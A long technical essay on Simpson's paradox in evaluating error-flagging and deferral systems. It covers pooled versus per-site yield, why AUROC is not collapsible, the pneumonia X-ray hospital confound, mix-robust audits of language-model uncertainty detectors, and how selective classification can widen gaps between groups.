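Pearl (2013) explains in *Understanding Simpson's Paradox* why no rule based on the numbers alone, such as "always trust the site figures", can work.

His example has 80 patients. Of the 40 who took a drug, 20 recovered, and of the 40 who didn't, 16 recovered, so the drug seems to help. But among men the recovery rate was 60 percent with the drug and 70 percent without it, and among women it was 20 percent with and 30 percent without. The separate figures are right, and the drug does harm. Men recover more often than women with or without the drug, and more men than women took it, which made the drug look good in the pooled figures.

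With the same numbers, the correct advice would be the opposite if the groups were patients with low and high blood pressure after treatment, and the drug worked partly by lowering blood pressure. Comparing only patients with the same blood pressure would then hide part of the drug's benefit. The combined figures would be the right ones to use, and they show that the drug helps.

Pearl's test for when to split the data is the back-door criterion. It requires that the choice under study not affect the grouping variable, and that the grouping variable block every indirect route linking the choice to the outcome through some other cause. In the drug example, sex meets both conditions because the drug doesn't change it and it accounts for the misleading link between drug and recovery. Blood pressure fails the first condition because the drug changes it.

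Splitting the data by a variable can be a mistake even when the variable comes before the treatment. Pearl describes a variable that may precede the treatment but has two hidden causes, one that also influences the treatment and one that also influences the outcome. Splitting by it would create a false link between treatment and outcome.

Whether the pooled figure is the right way to compare X and Y depends on why their flags are spread so unevenly across sites. If the sites share a review budget, the detector's scores determine how many reviews each site gets. The choice of detector then affects where reviews take place, as the drug affected blood pressure, so the pooled yield correctly measures what the agency gains by switching.

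But the spread could instead have arisen because managers at site A liked Y and ran most of their cases through it, while managers at site B preferred X. The site would then have the same role as sex in the drug example, because it influences both which detector flagged a case and how likely the flag is to be right. Y's high pooled yield would be due to site A's managers or its caseload, and only the site figures, or an average of them with the same weights for both detectors, would give a fair comparison.

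Pearl also gives a theorem that explains why local budgets remove the difficulty. An action that makes an outcome more likely in every subgroup must make it more likely overall, "provided that the action does not change the distribution of the subpopulations." Replacing one detector with the other meets this condition under local budgets, because the number of reviews at each site stays the same. Under a shared budget, the replacement can move reviews from one site to another, so the theorem no longer guarantees an overall improvement.

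Pearl considers the paradox resolved, but some philosophers disagree. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Bandyopadhyay and colleagues point out that a reversal is just as surprising when red and blue marbles are poured from two bags into a box, where causation plays no part. This objection concerns why reversals surprise people, so it does little to weaken Pearl's advice on when to split the data. *Simpson's Paradox Beyond Confounding*, by Dong, Cai and Zhao, raises the more practical problem that reversals can also arise from accidental associations, especially in small samples. There may then be no underlying cause for a causal diagram to represent.

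Splitting each site's results further may reverse the comparison again. In another of Pearl's examples, students who smoke get higher grades than those who don't, but lower grades within every age group, and higher grades again within every combination of age and parental income. A detector that is better at every site could likewise be worse on every type of case within each site. Weinberger (2023) argues from such reversals that statistics comparing how often police search different groups are evidence about discrimination only when combined with assumptions about what causes what.

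### How often do reversals happen?

Nobody seems to have documented a Simpson's reversal in the results of an error flagger or a deferral system. This is weak evidence that such reversals don't occur, because spotting one requires the number of flags and the number of errors found at every site for both systems being compared, and few developers publish these counts.

The closest real counterpart is the police clearance rate, the share of recorded crimes that the police solve. Like a yield, it depends on the mix of cases. Demers and Rossmo (2015), in *Simpson's paradox in Canadian police clearance rates*, examined 15 years of data from the 50 largest police jurisdictions in Canada and found 210 reversals. In four of them, the ordering flipped in all crime categories and subcategories. Fifty jurisdictions form 1,225 pairs, which gives more than 18,000 comparisons over 15 years, so about 1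 percent reversed if the search covered every pair in every year.

Kievit, Frankenhuis and colleagues (2013), in *Simpson's paradox in psychological science*, cite a simulation by Pavlides and Perlman in which 1.67 percent of random tables with two subgroups showed a full reversal. Demers and Rossmo add that the probability falls exponentially as the number of subgroups grows. A full reversal across twenty sites should therefore almost never happen by chance.

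Error flaggers that share a budget may be more prone to reversals than random tables are. A reversal requires one detector to concentrate its flags where yields are high while the other doesn't, which will happen routinely if only one detector has learned to tell the sites apart.

People are also bad at noticing reversals. Kievit and colleagues describe experiments by Fiedler and colleagues on a fictional university that admitted women at a lower rate than men overall, but at a higher rate in each of its two graduate schools. Participants saw that one school was harder to get into, that more women applied there, and that women did better in both. They still concluded from the overall figures that the university discriminated against women.

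A pooled score can mislead a buyer just as badly when it disagrees with only some of the separate results. Jadidinejad and colleagues compared two film recommendation models on about 200,000 ratings. The model with the better pooled score (0.373 against 0.369) was worse on 99 percent of the ratings, where it scored 0.339 against 0.350. Its lead came from the other 1 percent, where it scored 0.695 against 0.418. Those ratings were for the films that the existing recommendation system had probably shown most often. Each model was better on one part of the data, so this isn't a full reversal, but a company that chose by the pooled score would have picked the model that was worse on nearly all the ratings.

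*Rethinking How We Evaluate Methodological Progress in Health AI* (2026) proposes a measure for such cases, the task-level reversal rate. This is the share of comparisons, across every pair of algorithms on every task, that go the opposite way from the aggregate result. With sites in place of tasks, X and Y have a rate of 100 percent, because their ranking at both sites is the reverse of their ranking by pooled yield. Equal local budgets would rule out a rate of 100 percent for any pair of detectors, but not a rate of 90 percent. Y could still lose narrowly at nine offices out of ten and win the pooled comparison because of a large margin at the tenth.

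## Why can a pooled AUROC mislead about every site?

Pooled AUROC can be well above 0.5 for a flagger that is useless at every site, and only 0.5 for one that is perfect at every site. This is because AUROC compares errors with correct cases, and in pooled data many of those comparisons are between an error at one site and a correct case at another. These cross-site comparisons are irrelevant to a manager who reviews cases from only one site.

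### Comparisons within and between sites

Draw one error and one correct case at random from the pooled data. The error comes from site i with probability Wᵢ / W, which is that site's share of all errors. The correct case comes from site j with probability Cⱼ / C, where C counts correct cases. Let Aᵢⱼ be the probability that an error from site i has a higher score than a correct case from site j, with ties counting half. The two draws are independent, so their probabilities multiply:

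pooled AUROC = sum over all i and j of (Wᵢ / W) × (Cⱼ / C) × Aᵢⱼ

Aᵢⱼ is the ordinary site AUROC when i and j are the same site, and a cross-site comparison when they differ. *The Fairness of Risk Scores Beyond Classification* (Kallus and Zhou, 2019) named this kind of comparison the xAUC. The paper stated the decomposition for groups of people, and it works the same way for sites.

The table compares two flaggers at the same agency as before, whose northern office has 200 errors in 1,000 cases and whose southern office has 20 in 1,000. The office-only flagger, described earlier, can only tell the two offices apart. The shifted flagger ranks every error above every correct case within each office, but it scores every southern case above every northern one, perhaps because the southern forms are unfamiliar to the model.

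| Comparison | Weight | Office-only flagger | Shifted flagger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Northern error, northern correct case | 41% | 0.5 | 1 |
| Northern error, southern correct case | 50% | 1 | 0 |
| Southern error, northern correct case | 4% | 0 | 1 |
| Southern error, southern correct case | 5% | 0.5 | 1 |
| Pooled AUROC | | 0.73 | 0.50 |

The shifted flagger has the higher AUROC at both offices, 1 against 0.5, but a much lower pooled AUROC. Both flaggers scored the same cases, so the same weights apply to both. That would have made a reversal impossible for yield or capture. AUROC can still reverse because more than half of the weight in the pooled figure here belongs to comparisons between cases from different offices, which neither office's AUROC includes.

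The agency's choice of flagger should depend on how it allocates its 200 reviews. With a shared budget, the shifted flagger fills the queue with southern cases and finds only the 20 southern errors, while the office-only flagger finds about 40 in the north. With 100 reviews at each office, the shifted flagger finds 120 errors and the office-only flagger about 22. Choosing the flagger with the higher pooled AUROC therefore works for a shared budget but not for separate office budgets.

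The share of cross-site comparisons grows with the number of sites. If K sites have the same size and the same base error rate, comparisons within a site make up 1/K of the total. For a company with 50 such offices, 98 percent of the comparisons behind the pooled AUROC are between cases at different offices. Sudjianto and Liu (2025) warn in *Decomposing Global AUC into Cluster-Level Contributions for Localized Model Diagnostics* that inconsistent rankings between groups of cases can lower the overall figure even when the model ranks well inside every group.

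### Which measures are averages of the site figures?

The shifted flagger's pooled AUROC is lower than its AUROC at either office, so AUROC, like lift and balanced accuracy, isn't collapsible.

There are two definitions of collapsibility in use, as *Risk ratio, odds ratio, risk difference* explains. The stricter one requires the weights to be each subgroup's share of the population, and the looser one allows other weights. That paper deals with the effects of treatments, but the distinction carries over to the measures used here:

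| Measure | Weights that turn site figures into the pooled figure |
|---|---|
| Base error rate, accuracy | Each site's share of cases |
| Yield | Each site's share of reviews |
| Capture | Each site's share of errors |
| Share of correct cases flagged | Each site's share of correct cases |
| Lift, balanced accuracy, AUROC | None that work in general |

Base error rate and accuracy meet the strict definition, while yield, capture and the share of correct cases flagged meet only the loose one. A company can't calculate its pooled AUROC from site AUROCs and counts alone, because it also needs to know how the scores at each site compare with scores at the other sites.

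### A pneumonia detector that recognised the hospital

The best-known real case concerns a diagnostic model rather than an error flagger. In *Confounding variables can degrade generalization performance of radiological deep learning models*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained neural networks to detect pneumonia on chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and Mount Sinai Hospital in New York. Pneumonia was present in 34.2 percent of the Mount Sinai X-rays and 1.2 percent of the NIH ones.

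With such a large gap, a rule can get a high AUROC without using any information about the lungs. Zech and colleagues tested a trivial rule that ranked every Mount Sinai X-ray above every NIH one, and its AUROC on the joint test set was 0.861. In the full data, Mount Sinai had 91 percent of the pneumonia cases and the NIH had 80 percent of the X-rays without pneumonia. About 73 percent of all comparisons therefore pair a Mount Sinai pneumonia case with an NIH X-ray without pneumonia, and the rule gets all of them right. Adding half of the comparisons within each hospital gives 0.857, close to the 0.861 on the test set.

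The network trained on both hospitals' data had an AUROC of 0.931 on new X-rays from the same two hospitals. On X-rays from a third hospital system, in Indiana, its AUROC was 0.815, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 0.745 to 0.885. Recognising the hospital can't raise the Indiana figure, because every comparison there is between two X-rays from the same system.

Zech and colleagues trained a network to identify the hospital system an X-ray came from, and it was right on more than 99.9 percent of both the NIH and the Mount Sinai X-rays. If the pneumonia network separated the two hospitals perfectly, an average AUROC of about 0.79 within each hospital would have been enough to reach 0.931 on the pooled data. The 0.79 is calculated from the case counts, and the network may have relied on the hospital less than the calculation assumes.

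The drop from 0.931 to 0.815 could also have other causes. The Indiana data contained only 39 pneumonia cases, and the three sets of labels came from three different procedures. To isolate the effect of prevalence, Zech and colleagues built artificial training and test sets with 10,000 patients from each hospital and pneumonia in 5 percent of patients overall. When they made pneumonia roughly ten times as common at one hospital as at the other, the AUROC on the pooled test data was higher than when prevalence was equal, whichever hospital had the higher rate. The AUROC on the Indiana data did not rise. When prevalence was equal, the network did about as well on the Indiana data as on the pooled test data.

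At a single site, AUROC does not depend on the base rate, as Kallus and Zhou note. In pooled data, the weights on comparisons within and between sites depend on each site's base rate. If pneumonia is present in 5 percent of patients at each of two hospitals, ranking patients by hospital alone gives an AUROC of 0.5. If it is present in 9 percent at one and 1 percent at the other, the AUROC rises to 0.71, even though the overall rate is the same.

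A single hospital can have this problem as well, because its AUROC pools departments that can differ widely in how many of their patients are ill. Zech and colleagues found that a network could also identify which department of Mount Sinai had taken an X-ray.

### What the site AUROCs leave out

Publishing each site's AUROC would have exposed the office-only flagger. But if all sites share one queue, these figures are incomplete because they don't measure how cases from different sites rank against each other.

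Kallus and Zhou demonstrate this with a heart disease risk score fitted to data from the Framingham study, a long-running American health survey. Its AUROC was 0.768 for both women and men, so by this measure it worked equally well for both. But men who fell ill scored higher than women who stayed healthy 79.5 percent of the time, while women who fell ill scored higher than men who stayed healthy only 73.7 percent of the time. If a clinic offered a limited number of preventive appointments to the patients with the highest scores, women who needed one would lose their place to a healthy man more often than men who needed one would lose theirs to a healthy woman.

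The gap was larger in a second example, based on data about COMPAS, a commercial tool that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. The company that makes COMPAS had defended it partly by saying that its AUROC was similar for Black and white defendants. Kallus and Zhou trained their own model on the data to predict who would not reoffend. Its AUROC was slightly higher for Black defendants, at 0.737 against 0.701. Yet when a Black defendant who didn't reoffend was compared with a white defendant who reoffended violently, the model gave the Black defendant the better score only 60.4 percent of the time. With the races exchanged, the figure was 81.3 percent. They found a similar pattern with RankBoost, an algorithm designed to produce good rankings.

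An agency with a shared queue therefore needs the cross-site figures as well as the site figures. With 50 offices there are 2,450 cross-site figures, one for each ordered pair of offices, and many would be based on very few errors.

### Winning in every group and losing on the mix

The weights depend on the mix of cases, so changing the mix can change how two detectors compare, even if neither detector changes. *When Does an AUROC Comparison Survive a Change in Population Mix?* (Movahhedrad, Hasani Balyani and Mousavi Davoudi, 2026) examines when one detector stays ahead for every possible mix. It starts from the decomposition above, for which it also cites *Collapsibility of performance metrics in clinical predictive AI* (Matos and colleagues, 2026).

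Suppose detectors S and T score the same cases. Let qᵢ be the share of cases that come from group i, πᵢ the base error rate in that group, and p the pooled base error rate. Let dᵢⱼ be the xAUC of S minus the xAUC of T for errors from group i and correct cases from group j. Then:

pooled AUROC of S − pooled AUROC of T = [sum over all i and j of qᵢ × qⱼ × πᵢ × (1 − πⱼ) × dᵢⱼ] / [p × (1 − p)]

The denominator is always positive, so the sign of the numerator determines which detector has the higher pooled AUROC. The numerator is a quadratic form in the group shares. Each term contains a product of two shares, and the terms that pair different groups can be negative even when S wins in every group. If the pooled AUROC were a weighted average of the group AUROCs, each share would appear only once, and S would win overall whenever it won in every group.

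With two groups, the numerator has the form a × q₁² + 2b × q₁ × q₂ + c × q₂². The coefficients a and c come from S's leads within the groups, and b comes from the comparisons between them. S is at least level on every mix if a and c are not negative and b is at least −√(ac). If half the cases in each group are errors and S leads by 0.05 in both, S can trail by up to 0.05 on average in the cross-group comparisons and still be at least level on every mix. If it trails by more, it loses when the groups are mixed half and half.

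Checking the groups two at a time isn't enough either. Movahhedrad and colleagues construct an example with three groups, in each of which half the cases are errors. Detector S gives correct cases a score of 4 in group 1, 8 in group 2 and 12 in group 3, and gives errors one point more than correct cases in the same group. It therefore ranks every error above every correct case within each group, but ranks cases from different groups only by group number. Detector T ignores the groups. It gives every correct case a 0, and gives each error a 1 with probability 17/24 and a −1 otherwise, so its AUROC is 17/24 for any mix of groups.

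The AUROC of S is ½ + ½ × (q₁² + q₂² + q₃²), which falls as the cases spread over more groups:

| Mix | Detector S | Detector T |
|---|---|---|
| One group only | 1.000 | 0.708 |
| Two groups, half each | 0.750 | 0.708 |
| Three groups, a third each | 0.667 | 0.708 |

S has the higher AUROC in every group and on every mix of two groups, since it is ahead even on a half-and-half mix, which is its worst case. But it has the lower AUROC on the equal mix of all three. The same construction works for any number of groups. With twenty groups, one detector can have the higher AUROC on every mix of up to nineteen and the lower AUROC on the equal mix of all twenty.

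Movahhedrad and colleagues also prove that real scores can produce any pattern of wins and losses that a quadratic form of this kind can describe, up to scale. Checking every mix is therefore coNP-hard in general, which means that no known method can do it quickly in all cases as the number of groups grows. For three or four groups, an exact check is feasible.

For larger numbers, they check a grid of mixes and then correct for the mixes between grid points. If the shares are multiples of 1/m, the smallest lead on the grid is γ, and the largest lead within any single group is b, then the smallest lead on any mix is at least (mγ − b) / (m − 1). In the three-group example with m = 2, the smallest lead on the grid is 0.042, so checking only the grid would suggest that S wins on every mix. In fact S loses by 0.042 on one mix, which is consistent with the corrected bound of −0.208. A finer grid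 gives a tighter bound.

The audit can certify that one detector leads on every permitted mix, produce a specific mix on which the order reverses, or report that the evidence is insufficient. The analyst has to justify the permitted range of mixes before seeing the results, because choosing a convenient range afterward would change the claim.

### How often do detectors of language-model errors reverse?

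Movahhedrad and colleagues ran the audit on 11,019 answers from the language model Stable LM 2 12B to questions from four sets: general knowledge exams (MMLU), questions about a passage (CoQA), school mathematics (GSM8K) and trivia (TriviaQA). Each answer already had scores from an earlier benchmark, LM-Polygraph, for 35 methods that estimate how uncertain the model is. Uncertain answers are more likely to be wrong. The 35 methods form 595 pairs.

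Movahhedrad and colleagues divided the answers into two halves, one to search for reversals and one to check them. In the first half, 238 pairs of methods had one that won on all four tasks and on an equal mix of the tasks. In 62 of these pairs, the winner lost on some other mix. When the same mixes were tried on the second half, 55 of the 62 reversals appeared again. A fresh search of the second half found 66 reversals among 239 such pairs, so in more than a quarter of them, the method that won on every task could still lose on a pooled figure.

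One of these pairs compares sequence probability, the probability that the model assigned to its own answer, with NLI degree, which measures how much several sampled answers agree in meaning. Sequence probability had the higher AUROC on every task, by at least 0.014, and led by 0.080 on the equal mix. On the mix chosen to expose a reversal, it was behind by 0.079. In the first half of the data, it could fall behind by at least 0.01 once 13 percent of the cases moved from some tasks to others. In the second half, this took about 17 percent. A product launch could easily cause a shift of that size at a help desk.

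But many of the reversals depend on the benchmark's definition of a wrong answer. For CoQA, the released labels count an answer as correct only if it matches the reference text exactly, so a correct paraphrase counts as an error. Movahhedrad and colleagues repeated the check with scoring rules suited to each task and with AlignScore, an automatic measure of how well two texts agree. Only 13 of the 62 reversals held under all three definitions, and the loss by sequence probability was one of these 13. In one pair, the task winner was behind by 0.123 with the released labels and ahead by 0.216 with the task-specific rules.

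The count of 66 therefore reflects these labels at least as much as the 35 methods. Even 13 stable reversals out of 238 would be about 5 percent, enough to matter to someone choosing between products. But the study can't show how common such reversals are elsewhere, because it examined only one model's answers and counted a reversal if it occurred on any mix, including some that no organisation would ever meet. When every task had to make up at least 5 percent of the mix, the number of pairs whose order depends on the mix fell only from 419 to 350.

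### Rank alignment

All 66 reversals disappeared after rank alignment, which replaces each score with its percentile among the scores the same method gave on the same task. An answer that is more suspicious than 90 percent of the others on its task gets 0.9, whether the task is mathematics or trivia. The order within each task stays the same, so the task AUROCs don't change.

Gulati and Wunder's identity helps explain why this works. It equates the average capture with the average percentile of the errors among all pooled cases, so for a given base error rate that percentile determines AUROC. Normally, a case's percentile in the pool depends on the scores in every other group. After alignment, every group has the same distribution of scores, so a case has the same percentile in the pool as in its own group. The average percentile of all errors is then a weighted average of the group averages,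 so a detector that has a higher AUROC than another in every group must also have a higher AUROC on any mix of the groups.

Movahhedrad and colleagues estimated the percentiles on one half of the data and applied them to the other, so the alignment was only approximate. They added this test after seeing the main results. Before alignment, 422 of the 595 pairs changed order with the mix. After alignment, 347 still did, because many methods are better on some tasks and worse on others.

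Alignment discards any real difference in risk between sites. For the two flaggers at the northern and southern offices, it would lower the office-only flagger's pooled AUROC from 0.73 to 0.50, the right value for a flagger that is useless at both offices. It would raise the shifted flagger's pooled AUROC from 0.50 to 0.96. The result isn't 1 because alignment ranks the top tenth of southern cases equally with the top tenth of northern ones, even though most of those southern cases are correct.

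An agency that used aligned scores in a shared queue would in effect set local budgets, because each office would have the same share of its cases at the top. This is sensible if every office should get its fair share of reviews, but wasteful if the aim is to find as many errors as possible and some offices actually make more. Alignment requires no labelled errors, only enough scored cases from each site to estimate the percentiles.

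### Image errors, and the limits of the audit

Reversals were much rarer in a second test, on images. Movahhedrad and colleagues ran a standard image classifier, ResNet-50, on 1,000 photographs from ImageNet-C, a benchmark that degrades pictures with 15 types of corruption such as noise, blur and fog. They used three levels of severity, which gave 45,000 classifications. The classifier's error rate ranged from 24.7 percent on mildly brightened images to 93.0 percent on images with severe impulse noise, so the mix of corruptions and severities could have had a large effect on the pooled AUROC.

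The study compared four ways of scoring how likely the classifier was to be wrong. Comparing each pair of scores at three corruption severities gave 18 comparisons. The corruptions fell into four families (noise, blur, weather and digital). In 15 of the 18 comparisons, the same score won in every family on the first part of the data. On held-out images, the audit certified all 15 winners for every mix of the families.

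With the 15 corruption types kept separate, one score won on every type in 14 comparisons. The audit certified 10 of these, left 3 unresolved and found a reversal of at least 0.05 in the remaining one. Rank alignment changed none of these counts. The four scores may behave so similarly across corruption types because they are all calculated from the same outputs of one classifier. The 35 language-model methods are far more varied.

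The two studies certify or reject winners only for the answers and images they contain. Extending a result to new cases takes a lot of data. In a simulation of the three-group example, with its true gap of 0.042, the audit detected the reversal in none of 500 runs with 2,000 cases per group, 32 of 500 with 8,000, and all 500 with 32,000. Few offices have thousands of cases with verified answers.

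The audit also assumes that the groups themselves don't change when their proportions do. If caseworkers at one office start making a new kind of mistake, a certificate no longer applies. The three-group trap hasn't appeared in practice so far, since checking the tasks two at a time would have exposed every reversal in the language data. Movahhedrad and colleagues planned a replication with human-checked labels but haven't carried it out. They don't claim that their results apply to detectors of human error.

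### Averaging the site AUROCs

An obvious alternative to the pooled AUROC is the average of the site figures. *Estimating Uncertainty of Omnimodal Large Language Models via External Omnimodal Embeddings* (Ghinassi, La and Ong, 2026) takes this approach for models that accept text, sound, images and video. Its benchmark has 1,000 questions on audio, 1,480 on images, and two sets that combine audio and images, one with 1,000 multiple-choice questions and one with 250 open-ended questions. The paper summarises each detector by the plain average of its four AUROCs rather than by the AUROC of the pooled questions.

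Their results show that a detector can behave very differently on different kinds of question. On the audio questions, answers were more likely to be wrong when the model gave them more consistently, and this held for every signal based on agreement between repeated answers. A simpler signal, based on how widely the answers are spread in meaning, fixed this problem on audio but was no better than chance on the questions that combined sound and images.

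An unweighted average of the AUROCs for each question type leaves out comparisons between types, but it can still hide a failure on one type. A detector with AUROCs of 0.4, 0.7, 0.7 and 0.7 averages 0.625, which looks modestly useful, although on the first type it would tend to send correct answers to reviewers before wrong ones. The average also gives the 250 open-ended questions a quarter of the weight, even though they are only 7 percent of the questions.

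Movahhedrad and colleagues accept that a macro-average is appropriate when people use the rankings only within each task, but note that it omits comparisons between tasks. It therefore can't show how a detector will perform when one queue holds cases from all of them. An agency with a separate budget for each site can rely on the site AUROCs or their average, while an agency with a shared budget needs the pooled AUROC for a mix of cases close to its own.

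### From AUROC to the yield of a review budget

Even an exactly correct site AUROC doesn't determine the yield there, because AUROC reflects every possible budget, not just the one the office has.

Suppose an office has 1,000 cases, of which 100 are wrong, and can review 50. One flagger ranks 50 of the errors at the top and scatters the other 50 at random among the correct cases. The errors at the top rank above every correct case and the scattered ones rank above half of them on average, so the AUROC is 0.75. A second flagger puts 225 correct cases at the top, then all 100 errors, then the other 675 correct cases. Each error ranks above 675 of the 900 correct cases, so the AUROC is again 0.75. If the office reviews the top 50 cases, the yield is 100 percent with the first flagger and zero with the second.

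A higher AUROC narrows the range of possible yields, but every review can still go to a correct case if the budget is no larger than (1 − AUROC) × the number of correct cases. With an AUROC of 0.95, the first 45 reviews at this office could find no errors.

Real flaggers rarely fail so clearly, but the base error rate makes a large difference to yield even when a flagger ranks cases equally well at every site. Suppose the scores of errors and of correct cases both follow bell curves of the same width, and the AUROC is 0.80 at two offices. Each office reviews 5 percent of its cases. If 20 percent of cases are wrong at the first office and 2 percent at the second, the yield will be about 72 percent at the first and 12 percent at the second. A reviewer at the second office has to read about eight cases to find an error.

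## Does abstaining or deferring help every group?

An AI system that leaves its least confident cases undecided usually becomes more accurate on the rest, but some groups gain much less than others, and in some groups accuracy falls. Passing the undecided cases to people helps only if the people at a given site do better on those cases than the AI would have.

### Higher average accuracy, wider gaps

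In selective classification, a model answers only when its confidence reaches a cut-off and abstains otherwise. A higher cut-off means lower coverage. The finding that this can widen the gaps between groups goes back to Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*. They trained standard classifiers on five datasets in which models were already known to rely on misleading shortcuts:

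| Dataset | Task | Shortcut | Accuracy in the worst group as coverage falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | Is the person in the photo blond? | Gender | Falls |
| Waterbirds | Is this a waterbird or a landbird? | Water or land in the background | Mixed |
| CheXpert-device | Does the X-ray show fluid around the lung? | A chest drain or other device | Mixed |
| CivilComments | Is the online comment toxic? | Mention of Christianity | Mixed |
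| MultiNLI | Does one sentence follow from another? | Negation words | Rises slowly |

Each combination of correct answer and shortcut forms a group, such as waterbirds on a land background. Accuracy tends to be lowest in the rare groups where the shortcut gives the wrong answer. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images in Waterbirds show a waterbird on land, and fewer than 1 percent of the CelebA training photos show blond men.

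Average accuracy rose on all five datasets as the models answered fewer cases. Even on MultiNLI, where every group's accuracy rose, the gap between the two worst groups widened from 12 percentage points to 20 when the model answered only half of the cases. Accuracy rose from 65 to 75 percent in the worst group and from 77 to 95 percent in the second worst.

Doctors often treat fluid around the lung with a chest drain, so an X-ray model can learn to look for the drain. It then does badly on patients who have fluid but no drain, including those not yet diagnosed. The effect may be smaller in ordinary hospital data, because Jones and colleagues strengthened the shortcut by selecting training images in which fluid and devices went together 90 percent of the time.

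### Confident mistakes

To explain the pattern, Jones and colleagues use the margin. This is the model's confidence in its answer, counted as positive if the answer is right and negative if it is wrong. With a cut-off of τ, the model keeps right answers with a margin of τ or more and wrong answers with a margin of −τ or less. If F(τ) is the share of cases with a margin below τ, then:

accuracy on kept cases = (1 − F(τ)) / (F(−τ) + 1 − F(τ))

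Suppose the margins in two groups follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1. The curve for group A, which has 90 percent of the cases, is centred on 1, and the curve for group B is centred on −0.25. Here is what happens with a cut-off of 1:

| | Accuracy if the model answers everything | Accuracy with the cut-off | Coverage with the cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 84% | 96% | 52% |
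| Group B | 40% | 32% | 33% |
| Both | 80% | 91% | 50% |

Pooled accuracy rises by 11 points, while accuracy in group B falls by 8. The model is wrong more often than right in group B, and its mistakes there tend to have higher confidence than its correct answers. Removing low-confidence answers therefore increases the share of mistakes among the group's remaining answers.

Jones and colleagues prove that, for a wide family of symmetric margin distributions, including bell curves, raising the cut-off steadily increases accuracy in groups where the model gets at least half of all cases right and steadily lowers it in groups where the model gets fewer than half right. The proof doesn't cover every real case. In the worst groups of Waterbirds and CheXpert-device, where the margins were skewed toward confident mistakes, the model was right more than half the time, but accuracy first rose and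 then fell.

A group can gain from abstention and still get less than its share of the improvement. To measure this, Jones and colleagues construct a group-agnostic reference, which keeps the same numbers of right and wrong answers as the real classifier but picks them at random, regardless of group. In the example above, accuracy in group B would be 65 percent under the reference, compared with the actual 32 percent. The real classifiers also did substantially worse than the reference in their worst groups.

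Matching the reference is hard when the groups' error rates differ widely before any abstention. Suppose 25 percent of answers are wrong in the worst group and 5 percent elsewhere. For the worst group to match the reference when the cut-off first rises above zero, cases with almost no confidence must be at least five times as common in that group as in the others. Otherwise the cut-off removes too few of that group's errors.

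Jones and colleagues found similar patterns when they measured confidence another way, with Monte Carlo dropout. This method runs a model many times with random parts switched off and treats widely varying outputs as a sign of uncertainty.

### Making the groups equal first

If abstention magnifies existing gaps between groups, closing them beforehand should help. Jones and colleagues tested this with a training method called group DRO (distributionally robust optimisation), which minimises the highest group loss instead of the average loss. These models had much smaller gaps between groups when they answered every case. Accuracy in the worst group then rose consistently as coverage fell, at about the same rate as under the group-agnostic reference, though small shortfalls remained on Waterbirds and CheXpert-device.

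Group DRO requires a record of each training example's group, which many organisations don't keep. It also can't correct wrong labels. In two MultiNLI groups, accuracy dropped at very low coverage even after group DRO training. The researchers inspected the 20 most confident examples from those groups and found that 17 were mislabelled.

### What later work confirms and limits

*Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* used only datasets with known shortcuts, so it couldn't show how common the problem is. A follow-up, *The Margin Knows the Background* (Sahoo, Puhan and Mahanta, 2026), suggests that the problem depends on both the data and how the model measures confidence. It tested three models that classify a picture by comparing it with short text descriptions. It compared two confidence scores, the score of the model's best answer and the gap between the scores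 of its best and second-best answers.

On Waterbirds, with a target coverage of 80 percent, the earlier finding held for the gap score. The error rate in the worst group was clearly above the group-agnostic reference in five of six combinations of model and text descriptions. In one of those five, it was 28.1 percent, compared with 22.7 percent for the reference. There was no such excess with the best-answer score. On NICO++, a set of photographs of 60 kinds of object in six types of surroundings, neither score did clearly worse than the reference.

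The best-answer score also spread abstentions more evenly on Waterbirds. Coverage in the least-covered group was 4 to 6 points below overall coverage, compared with 13 to 22 points below with the gap score. But switching to the best-answer score raised the error rate on all answered cases by 1.5 to 2.3 points. On NICO++, the switch raised the error rate in the worst surroundings by 5.4 to 6.6 points.

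Adding random noise to a confidence score also evens out abstention rates across groups, because the noise is unrelated to group membership, but it makes the score worse at finding errors. Sahoo and colleagues therefore checked whether the best-answer score did better than a noisy version of the gap score. It did on Waterbirds, but not for one of the three models on NICO++. A vendor advertising equal abstention rates may have achieved them by making the confidence score less informative.

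An organisation can look for uneven coverage without knowing which answers are right. Let A be the probability that a randomly chosen member of a group gets a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen non-member. Sahoo and colleagues show that:

average coverage shortfall of the group = (1 − the group's share of cases) × (½ − A)

The average is over all possible levels of overall coverage. If a group has 10 percent of the cases and A is 0.4, its coverage is on average 9 percentage points below the overall figure. Like AUROC, this average can hide a larger shortfall at the coverage the organisation uses.

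Abstention methods need separate fairness checks for small groups. According to *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (2026), researchers typically test these methods for fairness only on broad groups, which leaves gaps between finer subgroups unaddressed. But abstention can also make fairness easier to achieve. The paper cites a result by Schreuder and Chzhen that a classifier that has to decide every case can't always meet certain fairness criteria.

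### What deferral adds at each site

When a deferral system passes a case to a person, the person's answer counts too. If cᵢ is coverage at site i, then:

- accuracy at site i = cᵢ × AI accuracy on kept cases + (1 − cᵢ) × human accuracy on deferred cases
- gain over the AI alone = (1 − cᵢ) × (human accuracy on deferred cases − AI accuracy on deferred cases)

Suppose two sites use the same system and have the same number of cases. The system defers 20 percent of cases at each site, and the AI would have got 60 percent of those right. Reviewers get 85 percent of the deferred cases right at the first site and 55 percent at the second.

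| | First site | Second site | Both sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI accuracy on kept cases | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| AI accuracy on deferred cases | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Human accuracy on deferred cases | 85% | 55% | 70% |
| Accuracy of the AI alone | 88% | 88% | 88% |
| Accuracy with deferral | 93% | 87% | 90% |
| Gain from deferral | +5 points | −1 point | +2 points |

The pooled gain of 2 points hides a loss at the second site. If that site had a tenth of all cases, the pooled gain would be 4.4 points and the loss would be even easier to miss. The AI's accuracy on the cases it keeps, which vendors often publish, is 95 percent at both sites and doesn't affect the gain.

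The reviewers at the second site may be competent. Deferred cases tend to be hard, so reviewers who get 55 percent of them right could do much better on ordinary cases. A reviewer's accuracy on all cases is therefore a poor substitute for their accuracy on deferred ones.

The second site may still want the system if its staff currently decide everything themselves. The relevant comparison is then:

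gain over people alone = cᵢ × (AI accuracy on kept cases − human accuracy on kept cases)

If staff at the second site get 85 percent of the kept cases right, the system beats them by 8 points (0.8 × 10). It would score 1 point higher if it never deferred.

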